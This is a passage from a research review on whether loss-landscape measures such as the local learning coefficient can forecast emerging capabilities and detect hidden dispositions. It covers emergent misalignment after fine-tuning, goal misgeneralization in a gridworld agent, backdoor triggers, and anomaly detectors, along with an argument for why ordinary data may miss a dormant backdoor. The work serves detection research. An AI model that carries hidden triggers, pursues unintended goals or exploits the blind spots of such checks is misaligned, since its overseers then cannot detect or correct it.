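Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, asked whether loss geometry changes before a probe can easily read a concept from the network. They studied 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of named entity, in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B.

For each concept, they trained a linear probe on a layer's activations and calculated how much of the loss gradient lay in the directions the probe used. This gradient is with respect to the activations, not the weights, so it doesn't measure degeneracy.

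Suppose a probe uses 10 directions out of 1,000. Ten random directions would capture 1% of the squared gradient on average. If the probe's directions capture 8%, that is eight times the random average, or three doublings. If a control probe trained on random labels captures 2%, that is one doubling. The "Concept Energy" is the difference, 3 − 1 = 2.

For 11 concepts in Pythia-410M, the first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in how well the probe could read the concept. For one other concept, the two came at about the same time. In Pythia-1B, the peak came first for nine concepts, at the same time for two and later for one.

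The result depends on using the first peak. Timing the energy by its highest peak instead puts it first for eight concepts in the smaller model and seven in the larger. Timing it by the point where half of the total positive energy had accumulated puts it first for only four in each. Nearly half of the layer curves had more than one peak.

The first peak has another drawback for forecasting, because nobody can recognise it until the curve has started to fall. The study also includes no concepts that the models were prevented from learning, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate.

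For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M, Concept Energy peaked at about step 360, and accuracy on grammatical sentences rose fastest between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the probe that Concept Energy was built from improved fastest at about step 300, so Concept Energy gave no earlier warning than the probe. Both require someone to name the concept and supply labelled examples.

### Chance differences between seeds

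Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten Pythia runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. All ten runs at both 160 and 410 million parameters learned it, but some smaller models never did. The timing varied widely among the runs that learned it, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

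The researchers also took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do a task and inserted them into the previous checkpoint. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the performance it lacked, so learning those patterns was the bottleneck.

Comparing only one run per model size can be misleading. Suppose the chance that a run acquires an ability rises smoothly from 30% to 70% as models get larger. One failed small model and one successful large model would suggest a sharp threshold that doesn't exist. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) found that in several tasks, runs tended either to succeed or to fail, and the probability of success changed continuously with size.

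This randomness doesn't rule out forecasts within a run. The seed affects when both the previous-token head and copying appear, and the head is visible before copying. But Howe's runs were an easy case, because the slowest took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest.

### Jumps created by the metric

A sharp jump can also come from the way researchers score an ability. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability 0.8, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right about 11% of the time. At 0.95 per token, it does so 60% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparently emergent abilities are "mirages" of this kind. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes the reply that some abilities appear once the pretraining loss falls below a certain level, even with continuous metrics.

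The objection does not account for the transitions discussed here. Baherwani and colleagues found sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, which is a continuous measure, as is Howe's copying advantage. But most late Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a sharp rise between adjacent ones shows only that the change took about 1,000 steps or fewer.

The choice of metric can still make a signal look misleadingly early. Aoyama and colleagues found that copying accuracy rose slightly after the average rank of the correct token improved. If the correct token moves from last place to second, its rank improves greatly but accuracy stays the same. An internal measure that rises as the rank improves would then seem to predict the jump in accuracy, even though the model's outputs had already begun to change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score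 where possible before claiming that an ability has emerged, and the same precaution makes sense before claiming that a signal came first.

### Has the LLC forecast a capability?

No one has yet forecast a capability in a language model from an LLC-type signal by these standards. Howe describes Hoogland and colleagues' stage detection as retrospective, and found no earlier work that scored warning signals as forecasts.

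The closest case is grokking, where Cullen and colleagues found that the local learning coefficient (LLC) peaked before their networks generalised. But they did not decide in advance what LLC change would count as a warning, or measure how often false warnings occurred in networks that never generalised. The Hessian trace also peaked early, so even a successful warning would not show that the LLC was needed.

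The public checkpoints from *PolyPythias* (2025) allow a better test, because they cover fifty pretraining runs, with several seeds for each model size. Howe argued that public checkpoints can't test forecasts for individual seeds, because the collections Howe used had only one run per configuration. With PolyPythias, researchers could set an LLC alarm using some of the seeds, then compare it with the loss and the Hessian trace on the others. Abilities that appear later in training would be better targets than copying, because there are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

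The small models that never learn a task could help measure false alarms, but some of them might have learned it with more training, so an alarm in those runs would not necessarily be false. Networks deliberately prevented from learning the task, like Howe's, would be a clearer test.

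## Stages in a gridworld agent's policy

An agent may start to pursue a different goal without any change in its scores on familiar tests. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues checked whether the LLC responds to such a change of goal. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely.

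### Regret in place of loss

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent in this experiment is a "mouse" that moves on a grid and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. If this takes *T* steps, its return is *g*^(*T*−1), where the discount rate *g* is slightly below 1 so that a later reward counts for less. With *g* = 0.98, the return is 0.83 after 10 steps and 0.68 after 20. A policy's regret is the best possible average return minus its own, so a mouse that takes 20 steps when it could take 10 has a regret of about 0.15.

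A Bayesian learner needs a probability for the data, which rewards don't provide. Elliott and colleagues therefore make a common modelling choice, borrowed from control theory, and give a cost *c* a weight of e^(−*c*). After *n* episodes, the weight of a parameter setting is its prior weight times exp(−*n* × estimated regret).

The learner also has to evaluate policies it has never tried, which it does by reweighting episodes that other policies produced. If an episode had two moves, each with probability 0.5 under the old policy and 0.8 under the new one, it counts 0.64/0.25 = 2.56 times as much in the estimate for the new policy. The environment's probabilities cancel in this ratio, so the learner doesn't need them.

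With these definitions, the researchers proved that Watanabe's free-energy formula still holds when regret replaces loss in both the formula and the definition of the LLC. Until enough episodes accumulate, a simple policy can therefore have more posterior weight than a complex policy with lower regret. The proof assumes that an action's result never depends on chance, or at least that an optimal policy is certain to get the best reward.

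### From drifting to the corner to finding the cheese

The grid has 11 × 11 open cells. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it is in a random cell. The mouse always starts in a random cell. The researchers trained networks with 15 convolutional layers using REINFORCE, a basic method that raises the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. There are only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret of any policy exactly.

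They varied the discount rate and the share of episodes with random cheese. The agents typically passed through three policies, with long plateaus and fast changes between them:

- The drift policy moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- The corner policy takes a shortest path to the top-left corner and collects the cheese if it is on the way.
- The cheese policy takes a shortest path to the cheese.

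All agents reached the drift policy quickly. How long they took to move on to the corner policy depended on the settings. If *α* is the share of episodes with random cheese, the number of training steps was about

−180 + 688*α* + 15.1/(1 − *g*)

This fit explained 99.3% of the variance. With *α* = 0.6, it gives about 740 steps for *g* = 0.97 and 990 for *g* = 0.98.

The effect of *g* makes sense because an agent with a higher *g* gains less from reaching the cheese sooner. If the mouse is on the top row, five cells from cheese in the corner, half of its moves under the drift policy run into the wall, so it needs ten steps on average instead of five. Switching to the corner policy raises its return by 0.087 if *g* is 0.98 but only by 0.047 if *g* is 0.99. At *g* = 0.99, agents with *α* = 0.6 or 0.7 skipped the corner policy and went straight from drifting to finding the cheese.

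### Opposing staircases

The researchers estimated the LLC in 25 runs with *α* = 0.6 and *g* = 0.98, settings they chose because most runs then went through all three policies. The regret fell sharply at each change of policy while the LLC rose sharply, the same "opposing staircases" that Chen and colleagues had found in the toy autoencoder. The regrets in this table are for agents that follow each policy exactly:

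| Policy | Regret | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.51 | 29.5 | 6.4 |
| Corner | 0.37 | 125.5 | 46.5 |
| Cheese | 0 | 328.3 | 84.7 |

The theory predicts this order, from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. However, the LLC adds little as a detector here, because the regret curve already shows both changes.

The estimates may also partly mirror the regret, as some estimates for Pythia-1B mirrored the loss. The sampler used *nβ* = 1,000, so an estimate of 328 means the average regret along the chain was 0.33 higher than at the checkpoint. The best possible return at these settings is 0.86, so the disturbed agents lost more than a third of it. If every chain ended at the same regret, the estimate would rise by 1,000 times the fall in regret, or about 140 at the first change of policy and 370 at the second. The measured rises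 were smaller, at 96 and 203.

Elliott and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In the 23 runs where they detected all three policies, they tested whether the LLC was a linear function of the regret and rejected this (*p* = 0.0001), though the relationship could still be nonlinear. Better evidence comes from the later parts of the corner and cheese stages, where the LLC gradually fell while the policy and its regret hardly changed. The researchers take this to mean that training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The overall size of the weights does not explain the pattern, since it rose steadily throughout training.

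### A change of policy that the regret does not show

The result most relevant to dispositions comes from estimating the LLC only on states with the cheese in the corner. The corner policy and the cheese policy both have zero regret on these states, so someone who tested the agent only there could not tell from its return which goal it was pursuing.

The LLC can still differ, because two policies with the same regret may tolerate different disturbances to the weights. Consider an agent with three weights. A habit *h* pushes it towards the corner regardless of the cheese. A weight *l* makes it go left when it sees cheese to the left, and a weight *u* makes it go up when it sees cheese above. For each move, the agent uses whichever push is stronger, and the push should equal 1. When the cheese is in the corner, the regret is

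(1 − max(*h*, *l*))² + (1 − max(*h*, *u*))²

One agent has *h* = 1 and *l* = *u* = 0, so it always heads for the corner. Another has *h* = 0 and *l* = *u* = 1, so it follows the cheese. Both have zero regret on these states, but they would behave differently if the cheese were elsewhere. Near the first agent's weights, the regret is 2(1 − *h*)², which depends only on *h*, so λ = 1/2. Near the second agent's weights, the regret is (1 − *l*)² + (1 − *u*)², which depends on both *l* and *u*, so λ = 1. The second agent has the higher λ because it relies on perceiving the cheese, even in states where always heading for the corner works equally well.

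The switch to the cheese policy was "frequently visible" on these states as a spike in the LLC or a sudden change in its slope. This is among the most direct evidence that the geometry can reflect a change of goal that performance on the same states does not show, but it is weak. LLC estimates from these states varied much more, within and between runs, than estimates from all the states. The researchers do not say in how many runs the switch was visible, or how often similar spikes appeared at other times. They also knew from the full set of states when each switch had happened. An earlier version of the paper reported "rapid increases" in the LLC on these states, and the current wording is more cautious.

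The spike also differs somewhat from the lasting rise that the three-weight example predicts. The spike could come from a brief reorganisation of the network rather than from the new policy depending on more weights.

The theory also does not guarantee a visible change in the LLC. If the first agent had separate habits for going left and going up, it would have two weights to keep at 1, and its λ would also be 1. Switching to the cheese policy would then leave the LLC unchanged. Even if the LLC did visibly change, that would not identify the new goal. The researchers learned the goal by watching where the mouse went when the cheese was somewhere else.

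### When the simpler goal wins

Elliott and colleagues connect their results to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. They point out that if one of their runs had stopped at about checkpoint 2,000, the agent would have headed for the corner instead of the cheese. In this case, its regret would have revealed this, because the training episodes included cheese in other places.

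The harder case is training with the cheese always in the corner. Both goals give zero regret however long training lasts, so, as in grokking, the theory predicts that training will favour the one with the lower LLC. Earlier work with a similar environment found that agents trained this way head for the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. This fits the theory if the corner policy also has the lower LLC on corner states, but the estimates on those states are too noisy to establish that. Learning the corner goal would also be hard to detect by looking for a jump in the LLC, because the agent never has to switch goals.

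The researchers extend the argument to agents that seek resources or control. Such behaviour helps in many environments, so a single policy of acquiring resources might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each environment, and the posterior might favour it even if its regret is higher. They did not test this, and the gridworld contains nothing for an agent to acquire.

### Does the geometry predict what gradient descent selects?

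All of these predictions concern the posterior. Whether they carry over to gradient descent is "a central open question", according to Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*. The paper, a September 2026 invitation to mathematicians, poses a version of this question as an open problem called "Opposing staircases".

The problem concerns deep linear networks, whose training can be solved exactly from suitable starting points. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and the loss falls in steps, with a plateau before each new pattern. Each plateau lies near a saddle, where the slope is zero but some directions lead down. The LLC is not defined at a saddle, because many nearby parameters have a lower loss and the low-loss volume does not shrink to zero. Levine asks for a quantity that is defined at saddles, and for a proof or disproof that it rises as the loss falls.

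One candidate is to count only parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. This may not work, because the candidate can fall along with the loss, as the smallest example shows. A network with two weights that has to learn *ab* = 1 has the loss (1 − *ab*)². Near the saddle at the origin, the loss is about 1 − 2*ab*, so the region within ε has an area proportional to ε log(1/ε), and the exponent is 1. At the solution, where the loss has fallen from 1 to 0, the exponent is 1/2.

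The theorem about regret applies to local minima, but the gridworld agents eventually left the drift and corner policies by following the gradient, which suggests that these plateaus may also be near saddles.

Stagewise learning can also be explained without a posterior. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025) finds that gradient descent passes near a series of saddles in several kinds of network, including convolutional ones. A network with one unit could compute the function at an early saddle, while the functions at later saddles require more units. Both accounts therefore predict progress from simple to complex solutions, and the opposing staircases are consistent with both. A case where the two accounts predict that solutions appear in different orders would be more informative.

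Another of Levine's problems resembles the one with the corner and the cheese. An agent on a line learns to imitate a player who collects a coin, which is at the right-hand end in all but a small share of episodes. The task is to calculate the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network has learned "move right" instead of "go to the coin". For linear policies, the answer is known and depends on how the input is encoded, not on the starting weights. The problem is unsolved for ordinary networks of finite width, even with only two hidden units and the coin always at the right.

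### What the gridworld leaves untested

Elliott and colleagues leave reinforcement learning on language models to future work. That setting would be harder to study. In the gridworld, they knew the possible policies and could measure how close an agent was to each one. There is no such list of a language model's dispositions, and some may show only in situations that testers never try.

Sampling would also be harder. Each LLC estimate used 144 million episodes (five chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 episodes per step), and for a language model, an episode could be a long answer or a whole task. The researchers also note that regret has an upper limit, so a chain that wanders too far ends up with about the regret of an arbitrary policy and gives little information about the checkpoint. This problem is less serious in supervised learning because cross-entropy loss has no such limit.

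The theory's assumption about randomness may also fail for language models. The model always appends its chosen token to the text, but replies from users and tools can vary, and so can a grader's score for the same answer.

Another difference is that the mouse's network started with random weights and had to learn each policy from scratch, while a language model starts reinforcement learning with abilities from pretraining. The training may mostly change which of those abilities the model uses, and the gridworld results do not show whether such a change would produce a step in the LLC.

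## Misalignment and hidden triggers in fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can give language models harmful dispositions. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow field makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 with models trained on insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how 6,000 examples of insecure code can lead a model to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely prevents this, so the code alone is not the cause.

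The same paper identifies a set of directions in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that carry broad misalignment and exist before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Fine-tuning may therefore mostly strengthen something the model already has, which would leave little new structure for a signal to detect.

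### A sudden turn or a gradual change

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In its smallest form, rank 1, the addition to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, whose directions researchers can follow through training.

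To find turns, they subtract a vector's position at a given step from its positions 5 steps earlier and 5 steps later, then compute the cosine of the angle between the two differences. The cosine is −1 if the path is straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle and 1 if it reverses. For example, a path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) scores 0 at the middle point.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another language model score them. The model became misaligned, and the direction measure spiked at about step 200, but they found no link between the spike and the misalignment scores. When they then trained the model on safe advice and on risky advice again, the spike did not return, and the measure went up and down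 throughout both phases.

This is weaker evidence against a transition than it sounds, because the spike came from a rank-1 adapter and the comparison scores came from a larger one. A second finding gives a clearer reason for caution about sudden changes. The misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

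Misalignment may also be a small part of what changes. *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) breaks the overall change in a model's answers into separate aspects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the change and worsened last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A signal that follows the total change, such as gradient size, could therefore peak before alignment has changed much.

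Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar delay. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both random seeds. For each run, the table gives the last checkpoint at which alignment was not significantly worse than in the secure copy, out of 40 training steps:

| Model | Last safe step | Share of the coding task learned by then |
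|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |

In the first DeepSeek run, alignment hardly differed from the secure copy's until step 8 and then fell sharply. Misalignment may have begun earlier, because a difference can exist before a statistical test detects it. Different kinds of misbehaviour may also start at different times. The study *Emergent Misalignment* tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every checkpoint and found that fine-tuning on medical data produced a sharp early rise in hallucination.

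In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Phi-4 on several narrow datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice. They found a smoother pattern, with misalignment in most cases rising steadily as the logarithm of the training loss fell, so halving the loss from 0.2 to 0.1 has about the same effect as halving it from 1 to 0.5. A model could therefore become much more misaligned late in training, when its loss is falling only slightly and its task score has levelled off, which would fit Schreiber and Goldstein's result.

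Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning-rate schedule for one model and looked for runs that had learned the bad data equally well but stayed better aligned. They compared pairs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. On 24 questions, the largest gap in alignment score within such a pair was about 16 points out of 100. On sets of 200 or more questions, it was between 1.5 and 4.1 points. So training loss predicted most of the misalignment in this setting. However, the graphs of misalignment against loss mostly use each run's final loss, and a smooth trend across finished runs does not rule out a sudden change during one of them.

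### Which of these signals need labels

The training loss, the size of the gradient and the direction of a LoRA vector are label-free, but the misalignment scores are not, because the model that assigns them needs a description of what to look for. Schreiber and Goldstein describe another method, by Fierro and Roger, that compares weight updates with a known misalignment direction. This method can detect emergent misalignment during training without testing the model's behaviour, but it resembles a probe, since someone has to find that direction first.

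No published study appears to have estimated the LLC during a fine-tuning run that produces emergent misalignment. Among the nearest work, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses training data attribution, which traces behaviour back to training examples. Zhang and colleagues leave sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises around the trained weights, to future work.

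The LLC would be most useful if two solutions fitted the bad data equally well. Soligo and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues describe, found that a model learns general misalignment much more easily than misalignment limited to the training topic. If the general solution also has the lower LLC on the fine-tuning data, the free-energy formula would favour it at equal loss. Researchers could test this by training one model to each solution and comparing their estimated LLCs. A rank-1 adapter would keep the sampling small, because it has only 10,000 parameters for a 5,000 × 5,000 weight matrix.

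### Flagging inputs that depend on other weights

Some dispositions stay hidden except on particular inputs. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions against emergent misalignment can leave it hidden in this way. A backdoor is a hidden disposition that someone plants deliberately, so that the model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger. Researchers can use backdoors to test detectors because they know which inputs contain the trigger.

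Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, flag suspicious inputs with a variant of the Bayesian influence function. They start an SGLD chain at the trained weights, using ordinary data, and at each step record the loss on a set of trusted examples and on the new input. They measure the new input's loss against the model's own original answer, so they don't need the correct one. If the model processes the new input in the usual way, disturbing the weights should affect its loss and the loss on the trusted examples similarly.

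Suppose the loss on a trusted example takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 at four points along the chain. A new input with losses of 2, 3, 5 and 6 at the same points has a correlation of 0.99 with that example, while one with losses of 5, 1, 6 and 4 has a correlation of 0.12. An input's basic score is its average correlation with all the trusted examples, and a low score marks the input as anomalous.

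The researchers tested this on backdoored image classifiers, in 25 combinations of dataset and attack. They used the Defense Effectiveness Rating, which is

(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

Using no defence scores 0.5. A defence that cuts an attack's success from 95% to 5% and costs 2 points of accuracy scores 0.94. With 5% of the training data poisoned, three versions of the method averaged 0.93, 0.91 and 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the next best defence. For each detector that needed a threshold, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest score, which requires knowing which inputs were triggered.

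With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the method's rating fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative. Some of this fall may come from weaker attacks, because an attack that rarely works leaves little for a defence to prevent.

The AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input looks more anomalous than a random normal one, was above 0.98 in all eight tests on the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors that examine the model's internal activity scored nearly as high on simple triggers that the model had learned well, but the best of them scored only 0.76 on a trigger that depended on the meaning of the context. The tests excluded inputs on which the backdoor failed, which were about half of the triggered inputs at one early Llama checkpoint.

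Even a detector with a high AUROC can produce many false alarms if triggers are rare. Suppose that at one threshold it catches 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. If one input in 10,000 is triggered, a million inputs will give 95 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama on a high-end GPU. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

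It is unclear how much the shape of the loss landscape contributes to these results. With the language-model settings of *γ* = 50,000 and *nβ* = 10, the chain is close to plain Gaussian noise in directions with curvature well below 5,000, and the score mostly compares the gradients of the two losses. None of the methods in the comparison replaced the chain with plain noise, so the results are stronger evidence that normal and triggered inputs depend on different weights than that degeneracy plays a special role.

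### The need for trusted examples

A low correlation shows only that an input depends on different weights from the examples it is compared with. The model therefore has to process the trusted examples normally, and correct answers do not guarantee that it does. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the basic version's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and the AUROC of a version comparing images class by class fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

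The class-by-class version still reached 0.988 with only 50 trusted images. Suitable examples are harder to find for emergent misalignment, because it affects answers to ordinary questions. If the same persona shapes the answers to both the trusted and new questions, their losses may rise and fall together, and the new answers would not stand out.

An anomaly can also be harmless. On a map of the correlations in one image classifier, harmless photographs of a kind not in the training data formed separate groups too.

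### Can ordinary data reveal a dormant disposition?

Hidden triggers raise a general difficulty for the LLC and similar signals, which researchers usually measure on ordinary data. The argument has three premises:

1. A model can acquire a disposition without changing its loss on ordinary data.
2. The weights that produce the disposition can then lie along directions that are flat for that data.
3. A signal measured only on that data does not register movement along those directions.

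If all three hold, the signal can miss the disposition completely.

A model with two weights shows how this could happen. Its output is *wx* + *vt*, where *x* is 1 or −1 with equal probability and *t* is 1 if a trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The right output is always *x*. On ordinary data *t* is 0, so the loss is (*w* − 1)² and doesn't depend on *v*. A harmless model with *v* = 0 and a backdoored one with *v* = 5 therefore have the same loss and the same λ of 1/2, and telling them apart requires triggered inputs.

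Backdoors leave the ordinary loss almost unchanged because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes, backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. In the gridworld, two policies had exactly the same loss when the cheese was in the corner. Emergent misalignment is less likely to leave the loss unchanged, since it changes answers to everyday questions and so should raise the loss on a set of good answers to them. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, also points out that fine-tuning on a few examples often changes unrelated behaviour. Such side effects could reveal a disposition that would otherwise stay hidden, although they need not be related to it.

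Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor occupies flat directions in an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters. They trained it on clean images, added a backdoor by further training, and computed the curvature of the loss in every direction, using trusted images. The 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, but it took the steepest 1,605 to reach 90% for triggered images. The weight change that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flatter directions.

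The premise holds approximately in this small network, but the separation is incomplete. The 1,605 directions are among the steepest 13%, so most of the triggered gradient is not in the flattest directions. The researchers' theory predicts successful detection if a ratio exceeds 1, and here it was only 1.15. They add that larger models may differ, and that their proof assumes a Hessian with no zero eigenvalues, whereas the Hessians of real networks do have them.

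A disposition can also use weights that the model needs for ordinary text. The persona directions in Qwen existed before fine-tuning. If the model uses them for tasks such as writing fictional villains, ordinary text partly constrains them. But when the researchers removed these directions from the weight updates instead of the activations, the misalignment rate hardly changed, at 26.6%. This suggests that training can produce the same disposition by changing other weights, some of which may matter less for ordinary text.

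The third premise is not true in general, because λ can differ between solutions with the same loss, as it did for the two three-weight gridworld agents. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks with equal training performance can also generalise differently because they compute their answers in different ways. But the LLC cannot reveal a disposition that is added to the ordinary computation without changing it, like the weight *v*.

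The argument shows that an unchanged LLC curve is poor evidence that no dormant disposition has formed, but not that ordinary data will always miss one.

### What other data can repair

Data that set off the disposition remove the flat direction. Suppose that a share *p* of the examples contain the trigger and we measure the loss against the backdoored model's own outputs. The loss becomes

(*w* − 1)² + *p*(*v* − 5)²

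and λ rises from 1/2 to 1, however small *p* is. But a practical estimate may hardly change. With *γ* = 300 and *nβ* = 30, the earlier formula for a quadratic landscape gives *v* a contribution of only 0.0001 if one example in 1,000 contains the trigger. If all of them do, the contribution is 0.083, the same as for *w*.

This matches a more general result from *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, in which Chen and Murfet (2025) prove, under certain assumptions, that LLC estimates are insensitive to patterns in the data weaker than some threshold. A few triggered examples in a large sample would therefore probably not show up in the estimate. Researchers would have to measure the triggered examples separately or raise the inverse temperature, which makes the estimate sensitive to weaker patterns. In the two-weight model, an *nβ* of a million would raise the contribution of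 *v* to 0.43 even with one triggered example in 1,000. But most of Ji and colleagues' chains in Pythia-1B failed their convergence checks at inverse temperatures that high.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues' method works without triggered examples in the data that drive the chain. In the two-weight model, ordinary data let the chain change *v* freely, which changes the loss on a triggered input but not on the trusted examples. The same flat direction that hides the backdoor from the LLC therefore makes the triggered input stand out. It can flag a trigger only once someone supplies an input containing it, so developers can't use the method to find out in advance that the model has one.

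The right inputs are easier to find for some planted backdoors. Microsoft found that a backdoored model can output some of its poisoned training examples, which narrows the search for the trigger. Approximate versions of a trigger often work too, so finding the exact one isn't necessary. There may be no such clues for a disposition that arises without poisoned examples.

Testing on many kinds of data helps only if some of the data triggers the disposition. Testers have no suitable input to measure if the model misbehaves only in situations they can't reproduce, such as after an event that hasn't happened yet.
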